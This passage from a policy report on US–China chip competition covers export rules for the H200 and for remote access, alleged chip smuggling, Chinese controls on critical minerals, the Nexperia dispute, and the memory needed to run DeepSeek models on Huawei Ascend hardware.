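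China has no single standard either. Alibaba's chip company T-Head made its accelerator software open source in July 2026, following Huawei and the GPU designer Moore Threads (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack*). In the same TrendForce forecast, accelerators that Chinese internet companies design for themselves take 23 per cent of the market. Huawei, Cambricon and other domestic suppliers share 56 per cent, and they do not all use CANN. A programmer who leaves CUDA may therefore have to support several Chinese platforms, which makes Nvidia's single platform more attractive to anyone who can still buy its chips.

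China and the US-aligned countries still share most standards in the layers further from the hardware. Huawei is a member of the foundation that runs PyTorch, and both sides still develop the RISC-V instruction set together. Chinese EDA suppliers use the same file formats as their American competitors, partly because many customers combine tools from both. Chinese designers have no separate EDA standard to move to and depend mostly on American programs, so an embargo could still do more damage in EDA than in any other part of chip design.

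## Western computing power that still reaches China

Chinese companies get computing power from American-designed accelerators in three ways. They buy some under US licences, and smugglers bring in others. The rest are in data centres outside China, in countries such as Malaysia, and Chinese companies use them over the internet.

Licensed chip sales are ordinary trade between the two supply chains, although either government can stop future deliveries. Chinese buyers of smuggled chips still rely on the US-aligned chain, even though the law has cut them off from it. When Chinese customers use chips in a foreign data centre, China gains no hardware, and the operator can end their access within a day. Chips already in China, whether licensed or smuggled, would keep working after an embargo.

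### The H200 rule

The H200, like the H100, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. It computes at the same speed as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It is more than six times as fast as the H20, the chip Nvidia made for China. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200 there. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Sellers still need a licence, but BIS now considers each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 GB/s and its total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak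 speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on:

H200: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

The H200 therefore qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, but the B200 does not.

The seller also has to meet several conditions:

- **Volume.** Shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them.
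- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's performance. The laboratory may have no financial interest in the sale.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer must secure its premises and screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The seller must give BIS a list of remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

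The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington charges a 25 per cent tariff when they enter the United States. On a chip valued at $25,000, that is $6,250. Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because BIS still has a presumption of refusing applications to do so.

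The rule also treats Chinese companies worse abroad than at home. A seller can get a case-by-case review for H200s going to Alibaba in Hangzhou, but BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence for the same chips going to an Alibaba data centre in another country.

### Beijing's limits and the chips delivered

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip to reduce China's dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power. In early November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so if the chips were there legally, they had already passed the American controls and only Beijing was keeping them off the mainland.

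Far fewer chips have been delivered. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Assuming a price of $25,000–30,000 a chip:

$2.4 billion / $30,000 = 80,000 chips

$2.4 billion / $25,000 = 96,000 chips

These figures are probably a little high, since the revenue may include other equipment. They fit a separate Reuters report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months.

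The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are harder to explain. If Nvidia's quarterly revenue covered all of them, the price would have been only $4,000 each, but at the assumed prices they would be worth $15–18 billion. Nvidia may not count a chip as sold until the buyer receives it, or the reported number may be too high. To send that many H200s to China legally under the volume cap, Nvidia would also need to have shipped at least 1.2 million for use in the United States.

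On 17 November, Colette Kress of Nvidia told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits are the most likely cause, because Nvidia had little reason to add to the chips already in Hong Kong. Political pressure in Washington over smuggling may also have contributed.

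The US government had stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025. This time it permitted the sales, but the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. Analysts disagree about whether buying them would have kept China dependent on American suppliers.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed indictment

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies on limited, indirect public evidence.

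Another method is to add up the cases that prosecutors have brought. This misses smuggling that investigators haven't found and includes allegations that a court may reject. The largest case began in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a company employee; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in April, but Sun signed a plea agreement in September.

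On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed a new version of the indictment. It added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, and connected the case to Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Prosecutors allege that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and helped arrange their shipment to China. They also allege that he owns a company that makes parts for Chinese missiles and radar. According to prosecutors, Liaw arranged for Megaspeed to receive more than 1,000 servers, some with Blackwell chips.

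The Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) says the case contains the Trump administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed facilitated smuggling. The US attorney in the case says some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part in the alleged smuggling scheme, and the company says it is cooperating with the government. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not supply, Oreskovic (2026) reports in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, told a Senate committee in early December that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened at the company's "customer's customer's customer".

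If a server costs $40,000 for each Hopper chip in it, or $60,000 for each Blackwell chip, the alleged $2.5 billion would buy about 62,000 Hoppers or 42,000 Blackwells. A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the total would be between 62,000 and 95,000 H100-equivalents. This estimate is rough because the real mix of chips and their prices are unknown.

Megaspeed's business also shows that the illegal route can closely resemble a legal one. Until November 2026, a cloud company in Singapore could generally rent Nvidia chips to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. Sending those customers the same servers without a licence would have been illegal.

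### Chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company can own chips in another country, usually through a subsidiary, or rent time on chips that someone else owns. Until recently, US rules treated these two arrangements very differently.

Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced accelerators to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the chips are going elsewhere. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing accelerators worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan, leaving companies unsure whether the older requirement still applied.

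In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that a seller needs a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad, for example in Malaysia, just as it would to supply the parent in China. Genuine data centre operators that were otherwise following the rules could keep using and servicing chips they already had until further notice.

Renting computing power was much less restricted. BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. A data centre could therefore give a Chinese customer access to chips that would have required a licence to ship to that customer.

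The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as treating remote access more like physical shipments. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, which suggests how much the White House cared about it.

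The rule requires a licence to supply advanced accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. In chips, that is:

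12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

12,000,000 / 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

This threshold is low for training large models. The Chinese internet companies that received about 10,000 H200s each got roughly thirteen times the threshold. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips among linked sites.

The rule also applies to operators that take on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. If those customers' use later passes the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever transfers the chips needs a licence. Centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case and warns that operators that continue without a licence may face restrictions on future supplies.

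The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers or videos to social media users. ByteDance could therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend videos, but the data centre would need a licence if ByteDance used them to train a language model. The same chips can do either job, so an operator may have trouble telling whether a customer still qualifies for the exemption.

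The November 2026 rule also requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. BIS considers these countries to have a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. But an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need to consider the separate rule on remote access if it had large Chinese customers.

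| Measure | Who needs a licence | In force |
|---|---|---|
| H200 rule | Sellers to buyers in mainland China or Macau; case-by-case review if the chip and sale meet the conditions | 15 January 2026 |
| Guidance on Chinese-owned companies | Sellers to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever they operate | Confirmed 31 May 2026; requirement dates from 2023 |
| Remote access | Suppliers and operators of data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | 19 November 2026; existing centres have until 17 February 2027 |
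| Five named countries | Sellers to most buyers there, except American-owned companies | 19 November 2026 |

Older rentals may still cause disputes. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about whether past arrangements were legal could be challenged. Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which said that cloud computing fell outside the export rules.

### China's response

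The Chinese government condemned the new rule the day after BIS filed it. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's trade with other countries. He said China would take necessary steps to protect its rights but did not say what steps. The Commerce Ministry also objected that the rule would disrupt the global semiconductor supply chain.

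Beijing was therefore protesting against limits on American chips abroad while keeping the H200 out of the mainland. This may be because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips for use at home but still have access to stronger foreign ones for their most demanding work.

Chinese analysts expect the restrictions to matter more for training new models than for running existing ones. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang, who thought the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are so expensive. Another analyst, Ma Jihua, said companies that had planned to run models on H200s would have to revise their plans, and that a long halt could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute,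 said Huawei and Cambricon chips could already do much of this work.

The state newspaper Global Times published these comments. It has reason to present domestic chips favourably, so Xiang's admission that China may stay behind in the best models is more informative.

White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that the US government would tighten the rules again if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

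### American chips and domestic supply

One H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.59 per Ascend. At that rate, McGuire's median estimate of 1 million Ascends equals about 590,000 H100-equivalents, and the high estimate of 2 million equals about 1.2 million.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | Period | Reliability |
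|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s delivered | 80,000–96,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Nvidia's revenue divided by an assumed price |
| H200s held in Hong Kong | 600,000 | November 2026 | Press report, hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue |
| Servers in the March 2026 case | 62,000–95,000 | Before March 2026 | Value alleged by prosecutors, divided by assumed prices |
| All smuggled chips | Roughly 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 2024 | Think-tank estimate from limited evidence; chips not converted |
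| Chips used abroad | Unknown | – | Contracts are mostly private |
| Huawei's output | 590,000–1.2 million | 2026 | Forecasts, with Epoch AI's average for each chip |

The rows cover different periods, so they should not be added. Some Hong Kong chips may have reached the mainland since the report. Still, the H200s delivered in one quarter and the servers in the largest smuggling case each equal only about a tenth of Huawei's forecast output for the year.

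The chips in Hong Kong would make a much bigger difference. If there are 600,000 of them, they equal about two-thirds of Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei. In that case, Beijing could add more computing power to the mainland by approving these imports than all the licensed deliveries provided in the quarter to October.

The table understates domestic output because Huawei isn't the only Chinese supplier. TrendForce's forecast that foreign companies would have 21 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026 provides a rough check. If Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators made up all of the Chinese companies' 79 per cent, the foreign share would be about 400,000 accelerators, assuming that each server had the same number of chips. That is several times the estimated H200 deliveries. TrendForce may have assumed that Beijing would allow more imports, or it may have included weaker foreign chips.

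H100-equivalents leave out memory bandwidth, which matters more for writing answers. An H200 has 4,800 GB/s, three times as much as Huawei's 950PR. Epoch AI's forecast includes about 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs. Their combined bandwidth would be:

750,000 × 1,600 + 320,000 × 4,000 + 430,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.9 billion GB/s

The 600,000 H200s would have 2.9 billion GB/s, about three-quarters as much, so measuring by bandwidth changes the comparison little. The H200s might be more useful than either figure suggests, since many Chinese programmers already know Nvidia's CUDA software.

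The largest gap in the evidence is how much computing power Chinese companies use abroad. Rented chips appear in the trade figures of the country where they are installed, and those figures don't identify the cloud company's customers. One data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents serving only Chinese companies would provide slightly more computing power than all the H200s delivered in the quarter to October. Licence applications from existing data centres should give BIS a better idea of the total by February 2027, but BIS does not normally publish individual applications.

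## Materials, minerals and older chips

China depends on American, Dutch and South Korean suppliers for advanced chips, but the US-aligned countries also depend on China. Chinese companies refine most of the world's gallium and rare earths, and they make or package a large share of the simple chips in cars and household appliances. Chinese chip factories buy photoresist and other materials from Japan.

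A country can sell nearly all of the world's supply of a material and still have little power over the buyers. If another supplier could take over within weeks at a slightly higher price, an embargo would do little harm. A two-cent component can be a chokepoint if replacing it takes a year. The length of a shortage is roughly:

shortage = time until a substitute arrives − time that stocks last

The cost of the substitute also matters, because it affects whether anyone will pay to have one ready in advance.

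### Gallium and germanium

Manufacturers use gallium to make compound semiconductors, which can emit light or handle high power and high frequencies better than silicon. They use gallium nitride for compact power converters and radar transmitters, and gallium arsenide for lasers and the radio chips in phones. AI accelerators are made of silicon, but AI data centres also need power converters and lasers for optical links.

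Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS), estimates that China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025. It is mostly a by-product of refining bauxite, the ore of aluminium. American companies used only about 19 tonnes that year, at an average import price of $580 a kilogram:

19,000 kg × $580 ≈ $11 million

Even at ten times the price, a year's supply of gallium would cost American users only about $110 million. The bigger problem is the time needed to reopen plants. American users had 3.4 tonnes in stock at the end of 2025, enough for about nine weeks. Plants outside China could make about 120 tonnes a year, six times American consumption, but most of them have closed. Kazakhstan stopped production in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. If reopening a plant took a year and no other gallium arrived, American users would run short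 for about ten months.

The actual ban did less damage. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, the day after Washington announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. USGS's *Gallium* (2025) reports that the Chinese price of gallium rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024. US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, even though the ban was in force until November. Canada, Japan and Germany had supplied two-thirds of American imports in 2021–24 while producing almost no primary gallium. They refine imported metal and recycle scrap, and some of what they sell probably comes from China. A ban that China could enforce in those countries would do much more damage.

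Companies have announced new gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The US Department of War has granted $29.9 million, almost three times what American users spend on gallium in a year, for a demonstration plant in Louisiana. Private investors have less reason to pay for such plants. China can make 1,600 tonnes a year and used little more than half of that capacity in 2025, so its producers could easily undercut a new competitor.

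China's position in germanium is weaker. China refines around 60 per cent of the world's supply, and companies in Belgium and Canada already produce germanium commercially. Chipmakers mix a little into silicon to make some transistors faster, but more germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses.

### Rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. Toolmakers coat the inside of etching machines with yttrium oxide, because plasma would otherwise erode the walls, causing particles to fall on the wafers. Neodymium magnets drive the motors in wafer stages and vacuum pumps, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps those magnets working when they get hot. A chipmaking machine needs only small amounts of these metals but cannot work without them.

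China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and an even larger share of the heavier ones, such as dysprosium. Rare earths are so alike chemically that separating them can take hundreds of steps. In December 2023 China banned exports of technology for extracting and separating them. The Australian company Lynas began producing dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025, but in small quantities.

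Japan's experience suggests how long it might take to replace Chinese supplies. After China cut rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, the Japanese government spent heavily on mines abroad, recycling and magnets that need less of them. China's share of Japan's supply took about a decade to fall from around 90 per cent to roughly 60. Heavy rare earths are therefore a much stronger chokepoint than gallium, even though China's share of gallium is higher.

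In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. By late that year, buyers outside China were reporting yttrium shortages and steep price rises.

### A Chinese rule for foreign-made goods

On 9 October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over goods made in other countries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required a Chinese permit for trade between two foreign countries in certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, and sputtering targets (the blocks of metal from which deposition machines make thin films). The rule mainly covered foreign products that contained listed Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value, or that were made using Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets.

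Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* compares these tests to the two American ones, the foreign direct product rule and the threshold for American content. The Chinese threshold of 0.1 per cent is far lower than the 25 per cent the US usually applies to goods going to China. If a Dutch company sold a €10,000 motor to Taiwan, €10 worth of Chinese dysprosium in its magnets would be enough to reach the threshold. A complete EUV scanner costing $350 million would need $350,000 worth of the listed metals, and it probably contains less. The rule would therefore have affected spare parts more than whole machines.

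The notice's targets also resembled those of American policy. The ministry said it would consider applications case by case if the goods were for logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the machines and materials to make them, or AI research with potential military uses. It would normally refuse permits for military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least 50 per cent owned by one of those companies. BIS had introduced its own 50 per cent rule less than two weeks earlier.

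The law firm Pillsbury's guide, *China suspends export controls*, notes that China's April controls exempted Chinese exports of electronic components made from magnet materials. The October notice covered foreign components containing the same materials, so it seems to have treated a Japanese component more strictly than a similar Chinese one. The notice would have been difficult to enforce because Chinese officials cannot inspect every shipment from Japan to the Netherlands. But Beijing, like Washington, could have punished a company by cutting off its future supplies.

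### The suspensions

The foreign content rule was due to begin on 1 December 2025 but never took effect. Under the trade truce, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended six of the October notices until 10 November 2026. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China moves to implement commitments under trade deal with U.S* (2025), the suspended notices included controls on five more rare earths: holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium. The suspension did not cover the April controls, so exporters still need licences for yttrium and dysprosium.

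AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the ministry has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The American suspension of the affiliates rule expires on the same day.

China suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US until 27 November 2026, then extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on selling goods with possible military uses to the American armed forces remains in place.

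| Material | Use in chips or chipmaking machines | China's share | Chinese controls in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power, radio and laser chips | 99% of primary production | Licences required; ban on sales to the US suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Germanium | Some silicon transistors; optical fibre | About 60% of refining | Same as gallium |
| Yttrium, dysprosium, terbium and four other rare earths | Chamber coatings; magnets for motors and pumps | About 90% of all rare-earth refining | Licences required since April 2025 |
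| Holmium, erbium, thulium, europium, ytterbium | Mainly lasers and optical fibre | As above | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | Magnets, sputtering targets and parts | – | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Beijing has continued to add individual companies to its export control lists despite the truce. Hsiao (2026), in *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*, reports that in June China barred sales of goods with possible military uses to ten American organisations and forbade anyone in other countries to pass such Chinese goods on to them.

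### Japanese materials in Chinese factories

Photoresist is the chipmaking material in which China is weakest. AI Futures Project puts Chinese producers' share of krypton fluoride and argon fluoride resist, the two kinds that DUV scanners need, at below 1 per cent. Chinese producers have barely begun research on resist for EUV.

Photoresist usually keeps for only six months to a year, even in cold storage, so stockpiling doesn't help much. A new supplier's resist may also react differently to light and heat, so engineers have to adjust the exposure, baking and etching steps and check the yield again. A sudden Japanese embargo on photoresist could therefore stop advanced production in China sooner than an embargo on new scanners would.

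Silicon wafers are easier to replace. Two Chinese companies, National Silicon Industry Group and Eswin, already make 30-centimetre wafers in volume, though Japanese wafers remain the safer choice for advanced chips, which tolerate fewer defects. China is strong in some gases, including the neon used in DUV lasers, but Japanese companies lead in purifying others, such as hydrogen fluoride, which factories use for etching and cleaning. The Japanese companies buy much of their raw hydrogen fluoride from China, so an embargo could hurt both sides.

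Japan has used such materials as leverage before. In July 2019 it tightened controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a plastic for displays to South Korea. South Korean factories kept running, partly because Japan continued to approve some shipments. Local companies soon replaced much of the hydrogen fluoride, but Samsung still needed Japanese-designed photoresist, some of it from a plant in Belgium. China would probably also find photoresist harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride.

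Japan would also risk retaliation. In February 2026, China put 20 Japanese organisations, including Mitsubishi Materials, on a watch list for goods with possible military uses, according to Global Times. Japanese chemical companies earn money from Chinese factories, which gives Tokyo another reason to let them keep selling.

### Older chips

Export controls leave Chinese factories fairly free to expand production of chips at 28 nm and older nodes, and state support has helped them do so. These chips include those that regulate the power supplies of AI servers. TrendForce forecast in late 2023 that China's share of the world's foundry capacity at these nodes would rise from 29 per cent that year to 33 per cent in 2027. A few months later it raised those figures to 31 and 39 per cent, which would put the share at about 37 per cent in 2026 if growth is steady. Both forecasts exclude companies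 such as Texas Instruments and Infineon that mainly make their own designs, so China's share of all older chips is probably lower.

American officials fear that subsidised Chinese factories will drive others out of business and that Beijing could later withhold supplies. They also worry about tampering, and a hidden circuit is much harder to find than a faulty batch. A Commerce Department survey published in December 2024 found Chinese-made older chips in about two-thirds of the products it covered. Roughly half of the companies surveyed, including some in the defence industry, did not know where their chips came from.

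Weapons are an important part of the security case because armed forces keep missiles and aircraft for decades, and guidance or radio systems often need proven chips more than fast ones. Investigators in Ukraine have found many older Western chips in Russian missiles, which shows that a country does not need a 7 nm factory to build such weapons. Schnebele says many defence systems also use gallium chips that have no effective substitute.

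The US raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors from 25 to 50 per cent in January 2025. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative decided that China's policies on older chips justified a further tariff, but set it at zero until June 2027. A 2022 law will bar federal agencies from buying many electronic products that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, starting in December 2027.

The tariff doesn't reach most of the trade, because many Chinese chips enter the US inside finished goods such as appliances. US customs has also usually treated a chip as coming from the country where it was packaged. A diode made in Germany and packaged in China can therefore count as Chinese, while a chip made in Shanghai and packaged in Malaysia can avoid the tariff. The procurement ban covers chips inside products, but contractors will have to trace parts that many of them have never tracked.

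### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, shows how much harm a shortage of older chips can do. It makes simple components such as diodes and transistors, and ships more than 110 billion of them a year, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Its annual revenue is about $2 billion, or about two cents per component. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took control of Nexperia in 2019, and BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024.

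Nexperia makes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments, or nearly 1.5 billion components a week, came from a packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). A transistor for a German car could therefore start in Hamburg, go to Dongguan for packaging and return to Germany.

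On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. The 1952 law had never been used before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). His order froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel for a year, though normal production could continue. In *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands accuses Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring money, technology and other assets to a foreign entity.

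Members of Nexperia's board brought a separate case to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Wingtech's Nexperia shares under independent management.

The American affiliates rule, which would have covered Nexperia because its owner was on the US Entity List, has the same date as the Dutch order. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to get an exemption. The Dutch government says it acted because of mismanagement and had no part in the court's decision. Wingtech alleges that Karremans tried to influence the court with a letter on 1 October, according to The Edge Singapore. American pressure may have affected the timing, but it does not disprove the accusations against Zhang.

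On 4 October, China responded to the Dutch measures by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites (Evertiq, *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention, China exports blocked*, 2025). The Edge Singapore reports that Honda and Volkswagen had to slow or pause production within weeks. Other companies make similar components, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it in an engine or brake system, and they had little stock. Nexperia's share of its market is far below China's 99 per cent share of gallium, yet the shortage of its components did more immediate damage.

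The dispute also split the company. Nexperia says that its Chinese units refused to pay for wafers, opened unauthorised bank accounts and told customers to pay into them. The Dutch headquarters began selling some wafers directly to customers, who could arrange packaging themselves. It estimated in November that the Chinese units had enough wafers and finished products for several months. By then China had agreed to let exports resume, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2026).

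Each half of Nexperia has since tried to replace what the other used to supply. The Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. The Chinese side can no longer get wafers from Hamburg and Manchester, but Chinese manufacturers began trial production of replacements in July and August. The head of the Chinese business told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have entirely Chinese supply chains by the end of 2026. The new wafers are 30 centimetres across instead of 20, so each holds more than twice as many components, and some prices have fallen.

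These are the company's own claims, and trial production doesn't show that carmakers will accept the parts. Still, replacing such wafers within about a year would be much faster than China's progress in lithography, because the technology is old and many Chinese factories already have suitable machines.

The legal fight has grown alongside the new supply chains. Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its managers in China for 8 billion yuan in May 2026, and in August a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. In the Netherlands, Nexperia has sued Wingtech, its own Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

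On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber allowed Nexperia's court-appointed managers to look for outside investors and forbade Wingtech to interfere. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that, according to Wingtech, fines could reach €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China and plans to appeal.

According to Wingtech, the plan Nexperia's managers prefer would leave Wingtech with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in the rest, which outside investors would control. The managers deny that they are currently preparing to sell a majority stake or split the company. If Wingtech's stake fell below 50 per cent and no other company on an American trade restriction list held shares, the rest of Nexperia would fall outside the American affiliates rule. Otherwise, if the rule returns on 10 January, Nexperia will need an exemption to keep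 buying American goods freely.

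## Running model weights on either side's chips

A model trained on American accelerators can run on Chinese ones, and vice versa. The weights need little or no change, but the software that runs them needs much more, and early versions on a new chip are often slow or give wrong answers. Moving the training of a large model to a new chip is even harder.

### What a weights file contains

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, large tables of numbers, for anyone to download. Huang (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a*, describes the download for V4-Flash, the smaller of two models that DeepSeek released in April 2026. It consists of 48 files of weights, an index to them, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into tokens, the numbers that the model takes as input. The configuration file gives the model's structure, which has 43 layers with 256 "experts"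 each, blocks of weights that the model uses only for some tokens. None of these files contains instructions for a particular chip.

To run the model, an operator also needs an inference engine, a program that loads the weights, schedules users' requests and calls the kernels that do the arithmetic. Two widely used open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. Most of an engine's code works with any accelerator, but each family of chips needs its own kernels. The operator also has to fit the model into the chips' memory, in a number format they support, and divide the work among them according to how fast they can exchange data.

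### How many chips a model needs

The memory that the weights take up is:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

A parameter is a single weight. For a model with one trillion of them on accelerators with 64 GB each:

at 8 bits: 1,000 × 8 / 8 = 1,000 GB, and 1,000 / 64 ≈ 15.6, so 16 accelerators

at 4 bits: 1,000 × 4 / 8 = 500 GB, and 500 / 64 ≈ 7.8, so 8 accelerators

These are minimums. Sixteen accelerators have 1,024 GB in total, which leaves 24 GB after the weights are loaded for working memory, including the model's record of each user's conversation. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, let the inference engine use 92 per cent of each accelerator's memory, or about 59 GB. At that setting, the weights alone would need 17 accelerators at 8 bits or 9 at 4 bits.

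Each of the Ascend 910C's two dies has 64 GB, according to *SMC-AI* (2026), so eight 910Cs have as much memory as the sixteen accelerators in this example. Smaller models can run on much older cards. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* explains how to run an 8-bit version on one server with eight 64 GB Ascend cards. Alauda's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W4A8)*, a software vendor's guide, covers a 4-bit version on eight cards with 32 GB each.

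| Version of V4-Flash | Weights | Ascend hardware | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit; Alauda | 151 GB | 8 × 32 GB | 256 GB |
| 8-bit; vLLM, with size from Yu | About 300 GB | 8 × 64 GB | 512 GB |
| 16-bit, with added image input; Yu | About 540 GB | 16 × 64 GB | 1,024 GB |

Running a model on chips with less memory costs more. The operator has to buy more chips, and each has less room for conversations, so the chips serve fewer users each time they read the weights.

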